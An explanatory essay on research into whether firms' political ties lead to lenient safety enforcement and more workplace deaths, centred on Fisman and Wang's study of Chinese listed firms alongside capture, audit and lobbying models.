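# Firms' political connections and their safety and accident records

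## What political connections are and how accidents are counted

A political connection is a tie that gives a firm access to government officials. Firms form these ties by hiring former officials as managers, paying lobbyists, donating to election campaigns, or having politicians as shareholders. Researchers have mostly studied how much firms gain from these ties. Fewer have studied whether the ties harm other people by making regulators less strict with connected firms, leading to more accidents.

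*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compares workplace deaths from 2008 to 2013 at publicly traded Chinese companies in hazardous industries such as coal mining, chemicals and construction. Politically connected firms averaged 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees a year, and unconnected firms averaged 0.024. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is roughly one death every fourteen months against one every four years. These are raw averages, and the connected firms were also bigger and the state owned more of their shares, so we can't tell from the gap alone how many of the deaths the connections caused.

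### Kinds of tie

Researchers can count only the political ties that leave a public record. Chinese listed companies name their top managers in their annual reports, and a data vendor sells the managers' résumés. Fisman and Wang used this information to classify a firm as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice-mayor of the firm's home city, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government. They excluded lower officials, who would not necessarily outrank the local safety authorities. *Connections as Liabilities*, a study of Chinese listed firms from 2012 to 2016, counts a firm as connected if any director or senior executive is a former government or Communist Party official, so the same company could easily be connected by one definition and unconnected by the other.

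Faccio (2002), in *Politically connected firms*, looked mainly for politicians still in office. A company counted if one of its top directors, or a shareholder with at least 10 percent of the votes, was a member of parliament, a minister or the head of state, or was "closely related" to a top official. Close relations could include friendship, but only where *The Economist*, *Forbes* or *Fortune* had mentioned it. (One French billionaire qualified because *Forbes* gave his friendship with President Chirac as his "sole hobby".)

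In the United States, the usual measures of political connections are lobbying and campaign money, because firms have to report much of both. A company lobbies when it pays people to press its case with politicians and their staff. Any company that spends $3,000 or more on lobbying in a quarter must file a federal report that names the issues. In *Mining for Favors*, Shcherbakova (2021) used these reports to identify US mining companies that had lobbied on mine safety law. Campaign money is smaller and more tightly limited. US firms spent $3.25 billion on lobbying in 2014, while the political action committees through which they can fund candidates gave $466 million. In *Politics and Finance*, a review of the field, Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) point out that some political spending has become harder to trace because the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling opened the way to "dark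 money" with little disclosure.

Officials can also own part of the firm, which gives them a direct interest in its profits. Such ownership is hardest to observe where it probably matters most. Fisman and Wang write that connected Chinese firms are often thought to give shares to local officials, but they had no data on individual shareholdings, so they could not test this.

State ownership differs from a political connection. The managers of a state-owned mine may have goals other than profit. Faccio excluded state-owned companies unless a politician sat on the board or held a large minority stake. Fisman and Wang included them and controlled statistically for the share of equity that government bodies held. This control was warranted because the average state stake was nearly 80 percent higher at connected firms.

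Political connections also differ from bribery, at least in principle. Faccio set out to study "perfectly legal connections", and Shcherbakova stresses that lobbyists try to persuade politicians and do not necessarily pay them. But Fisman and Wang suggest that a legal connection may make bribery less risky, because the manager and the regulators already know and trust each other. None of these studies had data that could distinguish firms that were merely well regarded from firms that were paying bribes.

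### What a tie is worth

The foundational evidence that political connections are worth money to firms comes from stock prices. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Fisman studied six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about the health of Indonesia's President Suharto hit the Jakarta stock exchange. Each time, shares of firms that depended more on Suharto did worse than those of firms that depended on him less. Fisman estimated that a sudden end to Suharto's rule would have cut the share prices of the best-connected firms by about 23 percentage points more than those of the least connected. This is a long extrapolation from those episodes, and it relies on investment bankers' guess that the whole market would have dropped by 20 percent.

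*Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2006) covered 47 countries and found that a firm's value rose significantly when it announced a new connection. Its 2002 draft covered 42 countries and found this gain only in highly corrupt ones. Connected firms made up almost 3 percent of listed corporations but close to 8 percent of world market value, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (2003).

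Political connections do not always make firms more profitable. In France, according to a summary in Review of Finance's *The Cost of Political Connections*, firms whose chief executive had once worked in a minister's cabinet earned a return on assets one to two percentage points lower than other firms did. They hired more and closed fewer plants before local elections, which helped politicians but apparently did not benefit shareholders. So a connection can carry obligations, and a connected firm does not necessarily receive favours.

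### The enforcement chain

One favour a firm might get from its political connections is lenient enforcement of safety rules. Leniency can enter at any step of the enforcement chain, which runs from a safety violation to the firm's final payment for it. US mining is a convenient example because the regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), has published data on every step, down to individual citations. About 327,000 miners worked at nearly 12,700 US mines in 2024, according to *Mine Safety* (2025), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

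The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and it can inspect more often. Inspectors write a citation for each violation they see. The agency can also pull miners out in cases of imminent danger, according to its *Mine Safety and Health Enforcement*. A separate MSHA office then calculates the fine, mostly by formula, from the seriousness of the violation, the size of the company, its past record, its negligence, and whether it fixed the problem in good faith.

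The company then has 30 days to contest a citation or a penalty before a judge of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of MSHA, according to MSHA's *Contesting Citations*. The company is supposed to pay any fine that remains, but MSHA has little power to make it do so. A mine that owes money can keep operating as long as it has fixed the violations. Shcherbakova cites an investigation that found nearly $70 million in overdue fines from 1994 to 2014. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported that 24 coal companies belonging to the family of Jim Justice, then the state's governor, agreed to pay more than $5 million in overdue fines and fees.

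Shcherbakova reasons that because a formula largely fixes the fine, a company that wants a smaller one should try to affect what the inspector writes down. But MSHA rotates its inspectors every year, which makes them hard to influence. Pressure more likely comes from above, when a company complains to a member of Congress, who passes the complaint on to the head of the agency. Judges are harder to reach because they hold their posts for life, but MSHA still has to send someone to argue its side of a contested case, and nervous officials can tell that person to argue less forcefully. This account is an inference, because the records show citations and fines but not contacts between companies, Congress and the agency.

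Political influence on the commission can also be open, because the president appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The Trump administration fired one of them in May 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the commission was on course to lose its quorum in August. Two months before the firing, an appeals court dismissed the labor secretary's request for power to settle contested mine cases without waiting for the commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Dismisses Labor Secretary's Bid to Scrap Citations* (2026).

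A study that looks at only one step of enforcement can therefore miss leniency at another. Two mines might receive the same number of citations, but one might have its fines cut on appeal and never pay the rest.

### Counting accidents

Citations and fines are the easiest outcomes to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a mine with few citations may be safe or may have inspectors who overlook violations. Akey and colleagues describe this as the basic difficulty of the subject, since researchers have to know both what the rules required and how far the firm fell short, and can seldom observe either. Bank enforcement actions, the formal orders and penalties that supervisors issue against banks, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Researchers studying banks most often have to rely on them because safety failures in banking do not usually kill anyone.

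Safety records can change or disappear. Chinese firms do not have to disclose the violations that inspectors find, so Fisman and Wang had to count violations reported in newspapers, which skews their list toward big companies and serious cases. DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey (2026) reported in January, in *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data*, that MSHA in the United States had stopped publishing data on its targeted inspections of repeat violators.

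Injuries are closer to what matters, but managers have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as one. They can record a sprained back as a sick day, for example. Deaths are harder to hide because they leave a body, a family and usually an official record, so Fisman and Wang preferred them as the "less gameable" outcome. They also had no injury figures for individual firms. Across provinces, 10 percent more deaths were associated with about 2 percent more injury claims, so deaths give some information about less serious harm, but not a great deal.

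Firms also hide deaths. Fisman and Wang cite a mine owner in Hebei province who nearly concealed an accident that killed 35 miners in 2008. When China tightened its disclosure rules that year, the share of listed firms reporting at least one death rose to eight times its 2007 level, an increase too large to be explained by more dangerous work. Fisman and Wang therefore start their sample in 2008. As a check, they also looked separately at accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to cover up.

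Deaths have two further drawbacks as a measure of safety. First, they are so rare that a few disasters can change the averages considerably. Only 13.5 percent of the yearly observations in the Chinese sample include a death. Second, a death rate needs a reliable count of workers, and construction workers in China are typically on contract rather than formal employees. If a company's headcount leaves them out but the accident records include them, its death rate will be too high. This could make connected firms look less safe than they are, because connected executives were most common in construction. Comparing firms only within the same industry removes part of that problem.

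### Telling cause from selection

Firms that seek political connections may already differ in risk from firms that do not, a problem known as selection. In Shcherbakova's mining data, companies that lobbied on mine safety had 15.7 inspections a quarter against 9.9 for the others, 8.7 citations per inspection against 5.8, and higher average fines. It is much more likely that large companies, and companies already in trouble with the regulator, have more reason to lobby than that lobbying made regulators stricter.

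Researchers have four main ways of dealing with this, and none is airtight.

With firm fixed effects, a researcher compares each firm only with itself at other times. If a chemical company hires a former vice-mayor in 2010, the researcher compares its death rate in the years with the vice-mayor to its rate in the years without. Anything permanent about the company, such as an old plant, doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison can still mislead if something else changed at the same time. For example, the company may have hired the vice-mayor because it was about to open a dangerous new site.

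An instrument is something that shifts a firm's political activity and affects its safety only through that activity. Shcherbakova's instrument was whether a legislator from a mining company's state sat on the congressional committees that oversee labour law. Companies with such a legislator were about 2 percentage points more likely to lobby on safety, from a base of 14.5 percent. The method is valid only if these legislators do nothing about local mines unless a company asks, and the 2-point difference is small, which makes precise estimates difficult.

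Close-election designs compare firms that backed narrow winners with firms that backed narrow losers. When one candidate wins with 50.2 percent of the vote and the other loses with 49.8, chance largely decides which firm gains a connection, so a later difference between the two groups across many such pairs probably comes from the connection. Akey and colleagues report that sales rose at firms on the winning side after such elections. The design works only where firms donate to candidates and races are tight, so it can't be used in China.

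Before-and-after comparisons follow firms through a change in the rules. In different years, Chinese provinces adopted "No safety, no promotion" laws, which made officials' careers depend on meeting safety targets. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate these laws' effect, because the average death rate in the Chinese sample was falling anyway, from 0.037 per 1,000 in 2008 to 0.011 in 2013. Researchers also need to look at provinces that had not yet passed a law, to estimate how far deaths would have fallen without one.

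Connections cause accidents through lax policing only if they weaken enforcement and weaker enforcement leads to more accidents. Even a well-designed study may test only one of these links. Akey and colleagues note that most research on leniency takes the firm's behaviour as given and examines only whether the regulator punished it, which tests the first link but not the second. A mine that escapes its fines might still ventilate its tunnels properly, since an explosion costs far more than a citation. Comparing death rates relates connections directly to accidents, but doesn't test whether enforcement explains the relationship. Connected firms would show the same excess of deaths if former officials were simply more reckless managers.

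## Why connections might raise or lower accident rates

Researchers disagree about whether to expect political connections to make firms more dangerous. Some expect regulators to go easy on connected firms, which then cut corners on safety. Others expect former officials to look after workers better than businesspeople do. Still others think connections mostly free firms from rules that never protected anyone. Each view implies different patterns of inspections, fines, deaths and profits, so evidence on those outcomes can help choose between them.

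### Regulatory capture

The best-known reason to expect leniency is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. People suspected this long before researchers studied it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of how the commission behaved, although it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected of it.

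The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard economic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler started from the state's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, it gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign money. Voters lose, but each loses so little that finding out about it isn't worth the trouble. But if a politician turns down ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone else.

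Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. This difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads.

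In Stigler's theory, firms want the state to regulate mostly their competitors, which limits the theory's use for predicting accidents. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, accepts that health and safety rules can do good overall and still favour big companies, which can more easily bear the cost of drug trials, for example. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suggested something similar about US limits on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. Once the large firms had paid to meet the limits, they stopped asking for looser ones, presumably because the expense would keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia or broad public support could equally explain why the rule survived. But if Viscusi was right, the industry's self-interest helped keep workers safe.

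A captured regulator might enforce strict rules that happen to suit large firms, or it might overlook their violations. To predict accidents, we need to explain how a regulator decides which firms to inspect.

### The audit model

Fisman and Wang's study of Chinese companies includes a small mathematical model of why political connections might raise or lower accident rates. The model follows the economist Gary Becker, who treated lawbreaking as a gamble that people take when the gain exceeds the expected punishment.

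A firm operates for two periods. At the start it decides whether to comply, by spending the required amount *s* on safety in each period, or to shirk. Only a firm that shirks can have a fatal accident, which happens with probability *p* in each period and leads to a fine *F*. An accident in the first period attracts so much scrutiny that the firm complies in the second. The regulator also decides at the start whether to audit the firm, which costs the regulator *a*. An audit makes a shirking firm pay the fine and spend *s* in both periods. If the regulator doesn't audit and workers die, the regulator's career suffers by an amount *D*.

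The regulator chooses whether to audit a firm. A firm that shirks and escapes an audit has an accident in the first period with probability *p*. If it has none, it has an accident in the second period with probability *p*, so the probability of an accident over the two periods is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). If the regulator thinks the firm shirks with probability *r*, leaving it alone costs *r* × *p*(2 − *p*) × *D* on average, and auditing it costs *a*.

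Suppose the regulator always audited. Then no firm would shirk, and the audits would be a waste. If it never audited, every firm would shirk, and audits would usually become worthwhile again. The two sides settle at the point where auditing and not auditing cost the regulator the same, which fixes the shirking rate:

r = a / (p(2 − p)D)

The firm's choice fixes the audit rate in the same way. Complying costs the firm 2*s*. Shirking costs 2*s* + *F* if the regulator audits. If the regulator doesn't, the firm expects to pay *p*(2 − *p*)*F* in fines, plus *ps*, because an accident in the first period would force it to spend *s* in the second. If *q* is the probability of an audit, shirking and complying cost the same when

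q(2s + F) + (1 − q)(ps + p(2 − p)F) = 2s

which rearranges to

1/q = 1 + F / ((s − pF)(2 − p))

This holds only if *s* is larger than *pF*. Otherwise the threat of a fine after an accident is enough to make firms comply without any audits. In China the condition was probably easy to meet. The law capped the fine on a firm at 300,000 yuan, less than $50,000, while the coal companies in Fisman and Wang's sample had to set aside a little over 1 percent of their revenue for safety. For a company with a billion yuan in revenue, that is more than 10 million yuan a year. But the authorities could also suspend a licence or close a mine, which would cost the company far more than the fine.

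Oddly, the shirking rate in the two formulas doesn't depend on the fine. If the government raised the fine moderately, the regulator would audit less often and firms would shirk as much as before. Firms' behaviour depends instead on the regulator's own stake, *a* and *D*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, so that *p*(2 − *p*) is 0.19, and *D* is 10. The regulator loses 0.5 by auditing an unconnected firm and 2.5 by auditing a connected one. Leaving a known shirker alone does an expected 0.19 × 10 = 1.9 of damage to the regulator's career. Unconnected firms therefore shirk with probability 0.5 / 1.9, or about 26 percent. For connected firms the ratio is 2.5 / 1.9, which is more than 1, so the regulator would lose more by auditing than by not auditing even if it knew the firm was shirking. It therefore never audits connected firms, and they always shirk.

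Suppose next that *D* doubles to 20, as it might under a "No safety, no promotion" law. The loss from leaving a shirker alone is now 3.8. Unconnected firms shirk about 13 percent of the time, and connected firms about 66 percent. The audit rate also depends on *s* and *F*, and is 16 percent when *s* = 1 and *F* = 5. The expected number of accidents can then be calculated from that rate.

| | D = 10 | D = 20 |
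|---|---|---|
| Unconnected firms that shirk | 26% | 13% |
| Unconnected firms that the regulator audits | 16% | 16% |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 unconnected firms | 42 | 21 |
| Connected firms that shirk | 100% | 66% |
| Connected firms that the regulator audits | 0% | 16% |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 connected firms | 190 | 105 |

The reform prevents 85 accidents per 1,000 connected firms and 21 per 1,000 unconnected ones. Fisman and Wang call this kind of shift a convergence between the two groups. Here the gap in accident rates narrows, but the connected firms' rate goes from 4.5 to 5 times that of unconnected firms, because connected firms still cost five times as much to audit. A smaller reform that left *D* below about 13.2 would prevent accidents only at unconnected firms, because auditing connected ones still wouldn't be worth it.

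The model also covers the decision to hire a former official. In a simpler version, where unconnected firms always comply, the former official takes a share of the firm's profit in return for keeping auditors away. Hiring one is profitable if *s* is at least as large as that share of profit plus *pF*. With the numbers above and a profit of 10 before safety costs, the firm gains as long as the official takes less than 5 percent. Firms that find safety most expensive gain the most, so they should be the most likely to seek connections. The theory therefore also implies the selection problem, since some of the extra deaths at connected firms could reflect the kind of work they do.

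Fisman and Wang assume that a connected executive loses all influence after a fatal accident, so the firm pays the fine, resumes spending on safety, and loses its profit advantage. A large enough rise in *D* should also make connections worthless, since the regulator would then audit connected firms as often as others. Profits at connected and unconnected firms should then converge, and firms should stop hiring former officials, but neither happened in China.

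Most of these results depend on the assumption that connected firms are harder to audit. One reason to believe this is that a powerful executive can make trouble for an inspector. Fisman and Wang cite an account of the coal industry in Chenzhou, in southern China, where well-connected mining companies could deter local officials from monitoring them at all. China's local safety boards were also poorly placed to resist, because they often answered to officials whose superiors rewarded them for investment and growth. Another reason is that connections can create trust, which makes bribery less risky.

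In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) argue that a company that spends heavily on politics shows regulators it is willing and able to fight their decisions. Regulators then leave it alone to avoid the fight, and the company complies less. This can happen without bribery or personal ties. In data on 63 privately operated US nuclear power plants, Gordon and Hafer found strong evidence that regulators monitored larger donors less even though those donors complied less. They found weaker support for their other prediction, that a company cuts its political spending once its problems become public. If they are right, a company can get lenient treatment without asking for it, so researchers may not find a phone call or a letter to Congress behind it.

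### Why connections might do no harm

Former officials may care more about workers. Fisman and Wang acknowledge that politicians plausibly give more weight to workers' welfare, relative to profit, than businesspeople do, and cite Chinese evidence for this view. French firms whose chief executives had worked in government closed fewer plants before elections, which suggests that political priorities can follow someone into management. Former officials may also have more to lose, because the public pays more attention to them and expects a stronger response when workers die. The argument that former officials care more about workers is less convincing for Chinese mayors, whose superiors had long judged them mainly on economic growth, because such a career might teach someone to put output first.

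Connections could also be harmless if the rules they get around are useless. A company needs dozens of approvals from separate government offices to run a coal mine or a chemical plant in China, and an executive who can hurry these along might save it months without endangering anyone. The strongest version of this argument is the "efficient grease" hypothesis, which holds that even bribery can help an economy by getting firms past bad rules. *Corruption and Development* (Bardhan 1997) quotes the economist Nathaniel Leff, who wrote in 1964 that when a government has made a mistake, "the course made possible by corruption may well be the better one". In a later model by Francis Lui, people in a queue bribe the clerk according to how much their time is worth, so those in the greatest hurry go first and the total cost of waiting falls.

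Bardhan's main objection is that bribes help create the red tape, because an official who earns money by speeding up files has a reason to slow them down first. Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, built a model in which an official can adjust the burden on each company, through taxes, licence delays or fire safety standards, and raises it to the most the company will bear. In the model, companies that pay more also face more obstruction, even after paying. Surveys of managers in dozens of countries fit this better than they fit the grease hypothesis. Within the same country, firms that reported more bribery also reported that senior managers spent more time dealing with officials. The survey asked how common irregular payments were, not what the firm itself had paid, so the test assumes that managers answered from their own experience.

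The grease hypothesis is probably weakest for safety rules. A company that skips a pointless import permit endangers nobody, but a bribe that gets round a driving test puts bad drivers on the road. Fisman and Wang cite a study in India by Bertrand and colleagues (2007), in which people with a financial incentive to get a driving licence quickly got one sooner, probably by bribery. Drivers who had probably bribed their way to a licence later did badly on driving tests.

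Lobbying might also reduce inspections legitimately, by giving regulators true information. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2024), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, explain why this is puzzling. If lobbying kept investigators away, guilty firms would have more reason to lobby than innocent ones. Regulators would then treat lobbying as a sign of guilt and first investigate the firms that lobby, so no firm would lobby.

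In one model of lobbying, the regulator commits in advance to how it will treat firms that disclose facts about themselves. Each firm knows how much it would gain from breaking a rule, and it can pay for lobbying to reveal this to the regulator, along with how much harm the violation would do. Suppose the punishment is 10, and an investigation catches a guilty firm 40 percent of the time and wrongly convicts an innocent one 4 percent of the time. If the regulator investigates, a guilty firm expects to lose 4 and an innocent one 0.4, so breaking the rule is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 3.6.

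An 11 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a firm that would gain only 1 from breaking the rule, so the regulator can promise to investigate it less if it discloses its situation. The firm will accept if lobbying costs less than the 0.29 it saves in wrongful punishment. A firm that would gain 12 will break the rule even if it is certain to be caught, so investigating it achieves nothing and the regulator lets it off in exchange for disclosure. The regulator may also let off firms whose violations would do little damage. It can then concentrate on the remaining firms, whose behaviour an investigation might change.

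Lobbying of this kind can't make the public worse off as long as the regulator wants what is best for the public, because the regulator could always refuse to reward it. But it might not reduce accidents, since Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel found that firms might break the rule more or less often than they would without it. They also treat deterrence as the only purpose of punishment, which is hard to accept for a mine. An inspector who finds dangerous gas can order the miners out, which saves lives even if it deters nobody.

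The theory also works best where the firms that gain most from a violation do the least harm. An earlier version, *Lobbying and Enforcement* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2020), gives the example of speeding. An excellent driver is less likely to crash, and so gains more from driving fast and endangers other people less. In mining the reverse is probably true, because a deep, gassy mine saves the most by skimping on ventilation and is also the most likely to explode. The earlier version also covers a self-interested regulator that benefits only from catching offenders. Such a regulator encourages the wrong firms to lobby, including some that would otherwise have obeyed the rule, and the public can end up worse off.

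A regulator may favour established firms even when nobody has tried to influence it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models an agency that approves drugs and guards its reputation for safety. Because an approval is hard to reverse, the agency waits until it has learned enough about the risk. It already knows more about companies that have submitted many drugs, so it approves their products sooner, even if their safety reputation is below average. By the same logic, a company might get a mining licence quickly just because officials know it best.

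### What each theory predicts

Carpenter concludes more broadly that much of the evidence cited for capture fits other explanations equally well. For example, connected firms might be inspected less often because regulators fear them, because connections remove useless rules ("efficient grease"), or because regulators have good reason to trust well-run companies. Deaths are better evidence for telling these explanations apart. If connections only remove useless rules, connected firms should have no more deaths than other firms, and if former officials care about workers, connected firms should have fewer.

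Firms' performance after an accident provides another test. If a connection protects a firm from the backlash, its profits and share price should hold up better than those of an unconnected firm. The audit model implies the opposite, because the firm loses its protection when workers die. If lobbying is informational, it should reduce penalties for well-run firms and increase them for badly run ones. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel report this pattern among US banks.

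The table compares connected firms with similar unconnected ones. Fisman and Wang worked out the audit model's predictions themselves, but several of the other entries are inferences from the theories.

| Theory | Inspections | Penalties | Accidents | Profits | After a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected firms cost more to audit | Fewer | Fewer, until workers die | More | Higher | Profits fall more than at other firms |
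| Connections also protect firms from the backlash | Fewer | Fewer, even after deaths | More | Higher | Profits fall less than at other firms |
| Stigler's capture | Lighter for established firms | Lighter for established firms | Could go either way | Higher for established firms | The regulator resists tougher rules |
| Former officials care more about workers | No clear difference | Fewer, because violations are rarer | Fewer | The same or lower | A stronger response from the firm |
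| Efficient grease | Fewer | Fewer | No difference | Higher | No special loss |
| Informational lobbying | Fewer if well run, more if badly run | Fewer if well run, more if badly run | Could go either way | Higher if well run | Outside the model |

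## Death rates at connected and unconnected Chinese firms

Fisman and Wang could test most of these predictions because they collected data on deaths, safety violations, profits and share prices for the same Chinese companies. They found more deaths at connected firms and some signs of lighter inspection, and connected firms lost more than others after a fatal accident. These results fit the audit model better than the alternatives, but the evidence on inspections is much weaker than the evidence on deaths.

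### Where the death counts come from

The sample covers all 276 publicly traded Chinese firms in the industries that the national safety regulator watched most closely. Chemical makers were the largest group, with 124 firms. Another 75 smelted metals, 37 ran mines or extracted oil and gas, 35 worked in construction, and 5 refined oil. The data run from 2008 to 2013 and include 1,475 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) and 1,332 deaths.

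Fisman and Wang took most of their death counts from the companies' own reports and checked them against the regulator's accident website. Both sources covered 1,186 firm-years and disagreed on only 14, by 38 deaths in total. For those 14, Fisman and Wang used the companies' figures, which were higher. Construction firms did not have to disclose deaths publicly, so Fisman and Wang obtained their accident records from the housing ministry. For 57 firm-years they had only newspaper reports, which showed 11 deaths. That is a far lower rate than in the other sources and probably an undercount.

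A firm's connection status for each year is its status on 31 December of the year before, so a connected manager was in place before any accident linked to the connection. Only 129 firm-years, about 9 percent, counted as connected. More than nine in ten of the connected managers came from city government, so the results are mostly about former mayors and vice-mayors.

### How much higher the death rate was

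Fisman and Wang used regressions to adjust for sales, profitability, investment, capital per worker and state ownership, and for differences between industries, provinces and years. Connected firms still had 0.048 more deaths per 1,000 employees a year than unconnected firms, or about one extra death every two years at a company with 10,000 workers. Unconnected firms averaged 0.024 deaths per 1,000 employees, so the connected rate was three times as high. The margin of error is wide, and the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.4 times as high.

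Some firms gained or lost a connected manager during these years, so Fisman and Wang could use firm fixed effects to compare the same company with and without a connection across 325 firm-years. The table shows how connected firms differed from unconnected ones in each comparison, with multiples calculated from the coefficients.

| | All firms | Firms that gained or lost a connection | The same firms, each compared with itself |
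|---|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per 1,000 employees | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| Death rate, as a multiple | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Number of deaths, as a multiple | 5.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Extra chance of at least one death in a year | 11 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| Extra chance of an accident killing three or more | 10 points | 14 points | 16 points |

Of these estimates, only the 9-point one could easily be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.12, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 12 percent of the time if connections made no difference. Severe accidents, which kill three or more people, happened at unconnected firms in 2.7 percent of firm-years, or 4.9 percent among firms that gained or lost a connection. The estimates imply that severe accidents were roughly four to five times as common at connected firms, though Fisman and Wang say more cautiously that they were over three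 times as common.

The third row comes from a model of the number of deaths rather than the death rate. Fisman and Wang describe one of its coefficients, 1.754, as a 578 percent increase, but it means 5.8 times as many deaths, a 478 percent increase. With no adjustments, the model gives seven times as many deaths at connected firms. Connected firms also had nearly seven times as many employees, so that ratio is almost no evidence of greater danger, and the death rate is a better guide.

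But the gap between connected and unconnected firms also depends on how you average the death rate. Fisman and Wang gave every firm-year the same weight, regardless of the firm's size. Dividing the average number of deaths by the average number of employees instead gives 0.066 deaths per 1,000 employees at connected firms and 0.064 at unconnected ones. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from a few giant companies that were connected throughout the period, averaged over 200,000 employees, and had only about 0.03 deaths per 1,000. Among firms that gained or lost a connection, the same calculation still gives a rate about twice as high with a connection (0.157) as without one (0.075).

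Giving each firm the same weight is better suited to testing whether a connection changes how a firm behaves than to estimating how many more workers die because of connections. Of the 1,332 deaths, 162 occurred at one company in a single year, enough to shift any figure based on totals.

Extreme values also inflated the best-known estimate from this research, which is now out of date. Fisman and Wang's 2013 draft, which covered 933 firm-years and 1,000 deaths up to 2011, reported a death rate five times as high at connected firms, 0.520 against 0.099 per 1,000 employees. (Its introduction gave the rates as 5 and 1 per 1,000, ten times the figures in its own table.) One firm-year in that draft had a rate of 11.4 per 1,000. The 2015 version capped the highest 1 percent of rates at 0.366, and the estimate fell to two to three times. Fisman and Wang's published article in the *Review of Economic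 Studies* gives the lower figure. In July 2015, Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* still reported "five times higher".

### Whether inspectors looked away

If inspectors avoid connected firms, those firms should have fewer violations on record, at least until someone dies. Fisman and Wang searched Chinese newspapers for words such as "fine" and "suspend production", and research assistants read the 6,265 resulting stories to identify major safety violations.

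Among firms that gained or lost a connection, in years without a death, newspapers reported violations in 8 of 173 firm-years without a connected manager (4.6 percent) and in none of the 64 with one. If connections made no difference, we would expect about two of the eight reports to come from firm-years with a connected manager, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

In years with a death, newspapers reported violations at 16.0 percent of unconnected firms and 15.8 percent of connected ones. Connections apparently didn't protect firms once workers had died, which is what the audit model implies.

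Newspaper reports are an imperfect record of what inspectors do. An editor might hesitate to report a minor violation at a company run by the city's former vice-mayor, but would find it harder to ignore a violation at a company where miners had just died. Such selective reporting would produce the same pattern even if inspectors treated every firm alike.

Fisman and Wang also used a second measure, pollution fines listed by a Beijing non-profit. Firms that gained or lost a connection were fined in 7.1 percent of the years when they were connected and 17.0 percent of the years when they were not. That gap is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), although it shrinks to about 7 points after adjusting for industry, province and year. There was no gap in the full sample, which Fisman and Wang attribute to unconnected firms being much smaller. The main problem with this measure is that a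 firm might have few fines because it pollutes less. Deaths and fines together are more informative, because if connected firms simply ran their plants better, we would expect them to have fewer deaths as well as fewer fines.

### After a fatal accident

Connected firms were more profitable in ordinary years. Their return on assets, or profit as a share of everything the company owns, was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of similar unconnected firms. Among firms that gained or lost a connection, the difference was 1.1 points. Spending less on safety could account for a good part of these differences. The government required construction firms to set aside 2 percent of project costs for safety, and chemical firms set aside about 0.7 percent of revenue. Fisman and Wang note that connections bring many other benefits, and their data don't include firms' safety spending.

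Connected firms' extra profit disappeared in the year after a fatal accident. Among firms that gained or lost a connection, those connected when workers died did about 1.4 points worse than if they had been unconnected.

Share prices at connected firms also fell after accidents. Fisman and Wang could date 284 accidents exactly. They dropped any that came within 30 trading days of an earlier one at the same company, because many construction firms had several accidents close together. That and a few other exclusions left 210 accidents, about a quarter of them at connected firms. For each, they compared the share price with what a standard model of stock returns predicted. Connected firms had lost 1.4 percent relative to unconnected ones three trading days after an accident, and 8.7 percent after 30 trading days, although the true 30-day figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 percent.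 Share prices at unconnected firms barely moved. The decline was slow, probably because most companies didn't announce the deaths when they happened.

Investors may have expected the connected manager to leave after a fatal accident, and many did. Among connected firms, 44.7 percent still had a connection the year after a year with deaths, compared with 64.0 percent after a year without deaths. But losing the job rarely ended the manager's career. In the 26 cases where a firm lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, 19 managers took another high-level post, four retired and three went to semi-governmental agencies. Fisman and Wang describe a former politician who was deputy chief executive of a coal company when an accident killed 38 workers in 2001. He later became chief executive of another coal company, where an explosion killed 24 miners in 2004. The threat of dismissal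 does little to make managers careful if they can expect another good job after a disaster.

These results count against the idea that connections protect firms from the backlash after deaths. They don't show that the firms lost money because they had to resume safety spending. A company that loses a former vice-mayor may also lose cheap loans, quick permits and government contracts, which would also reduce its profits.

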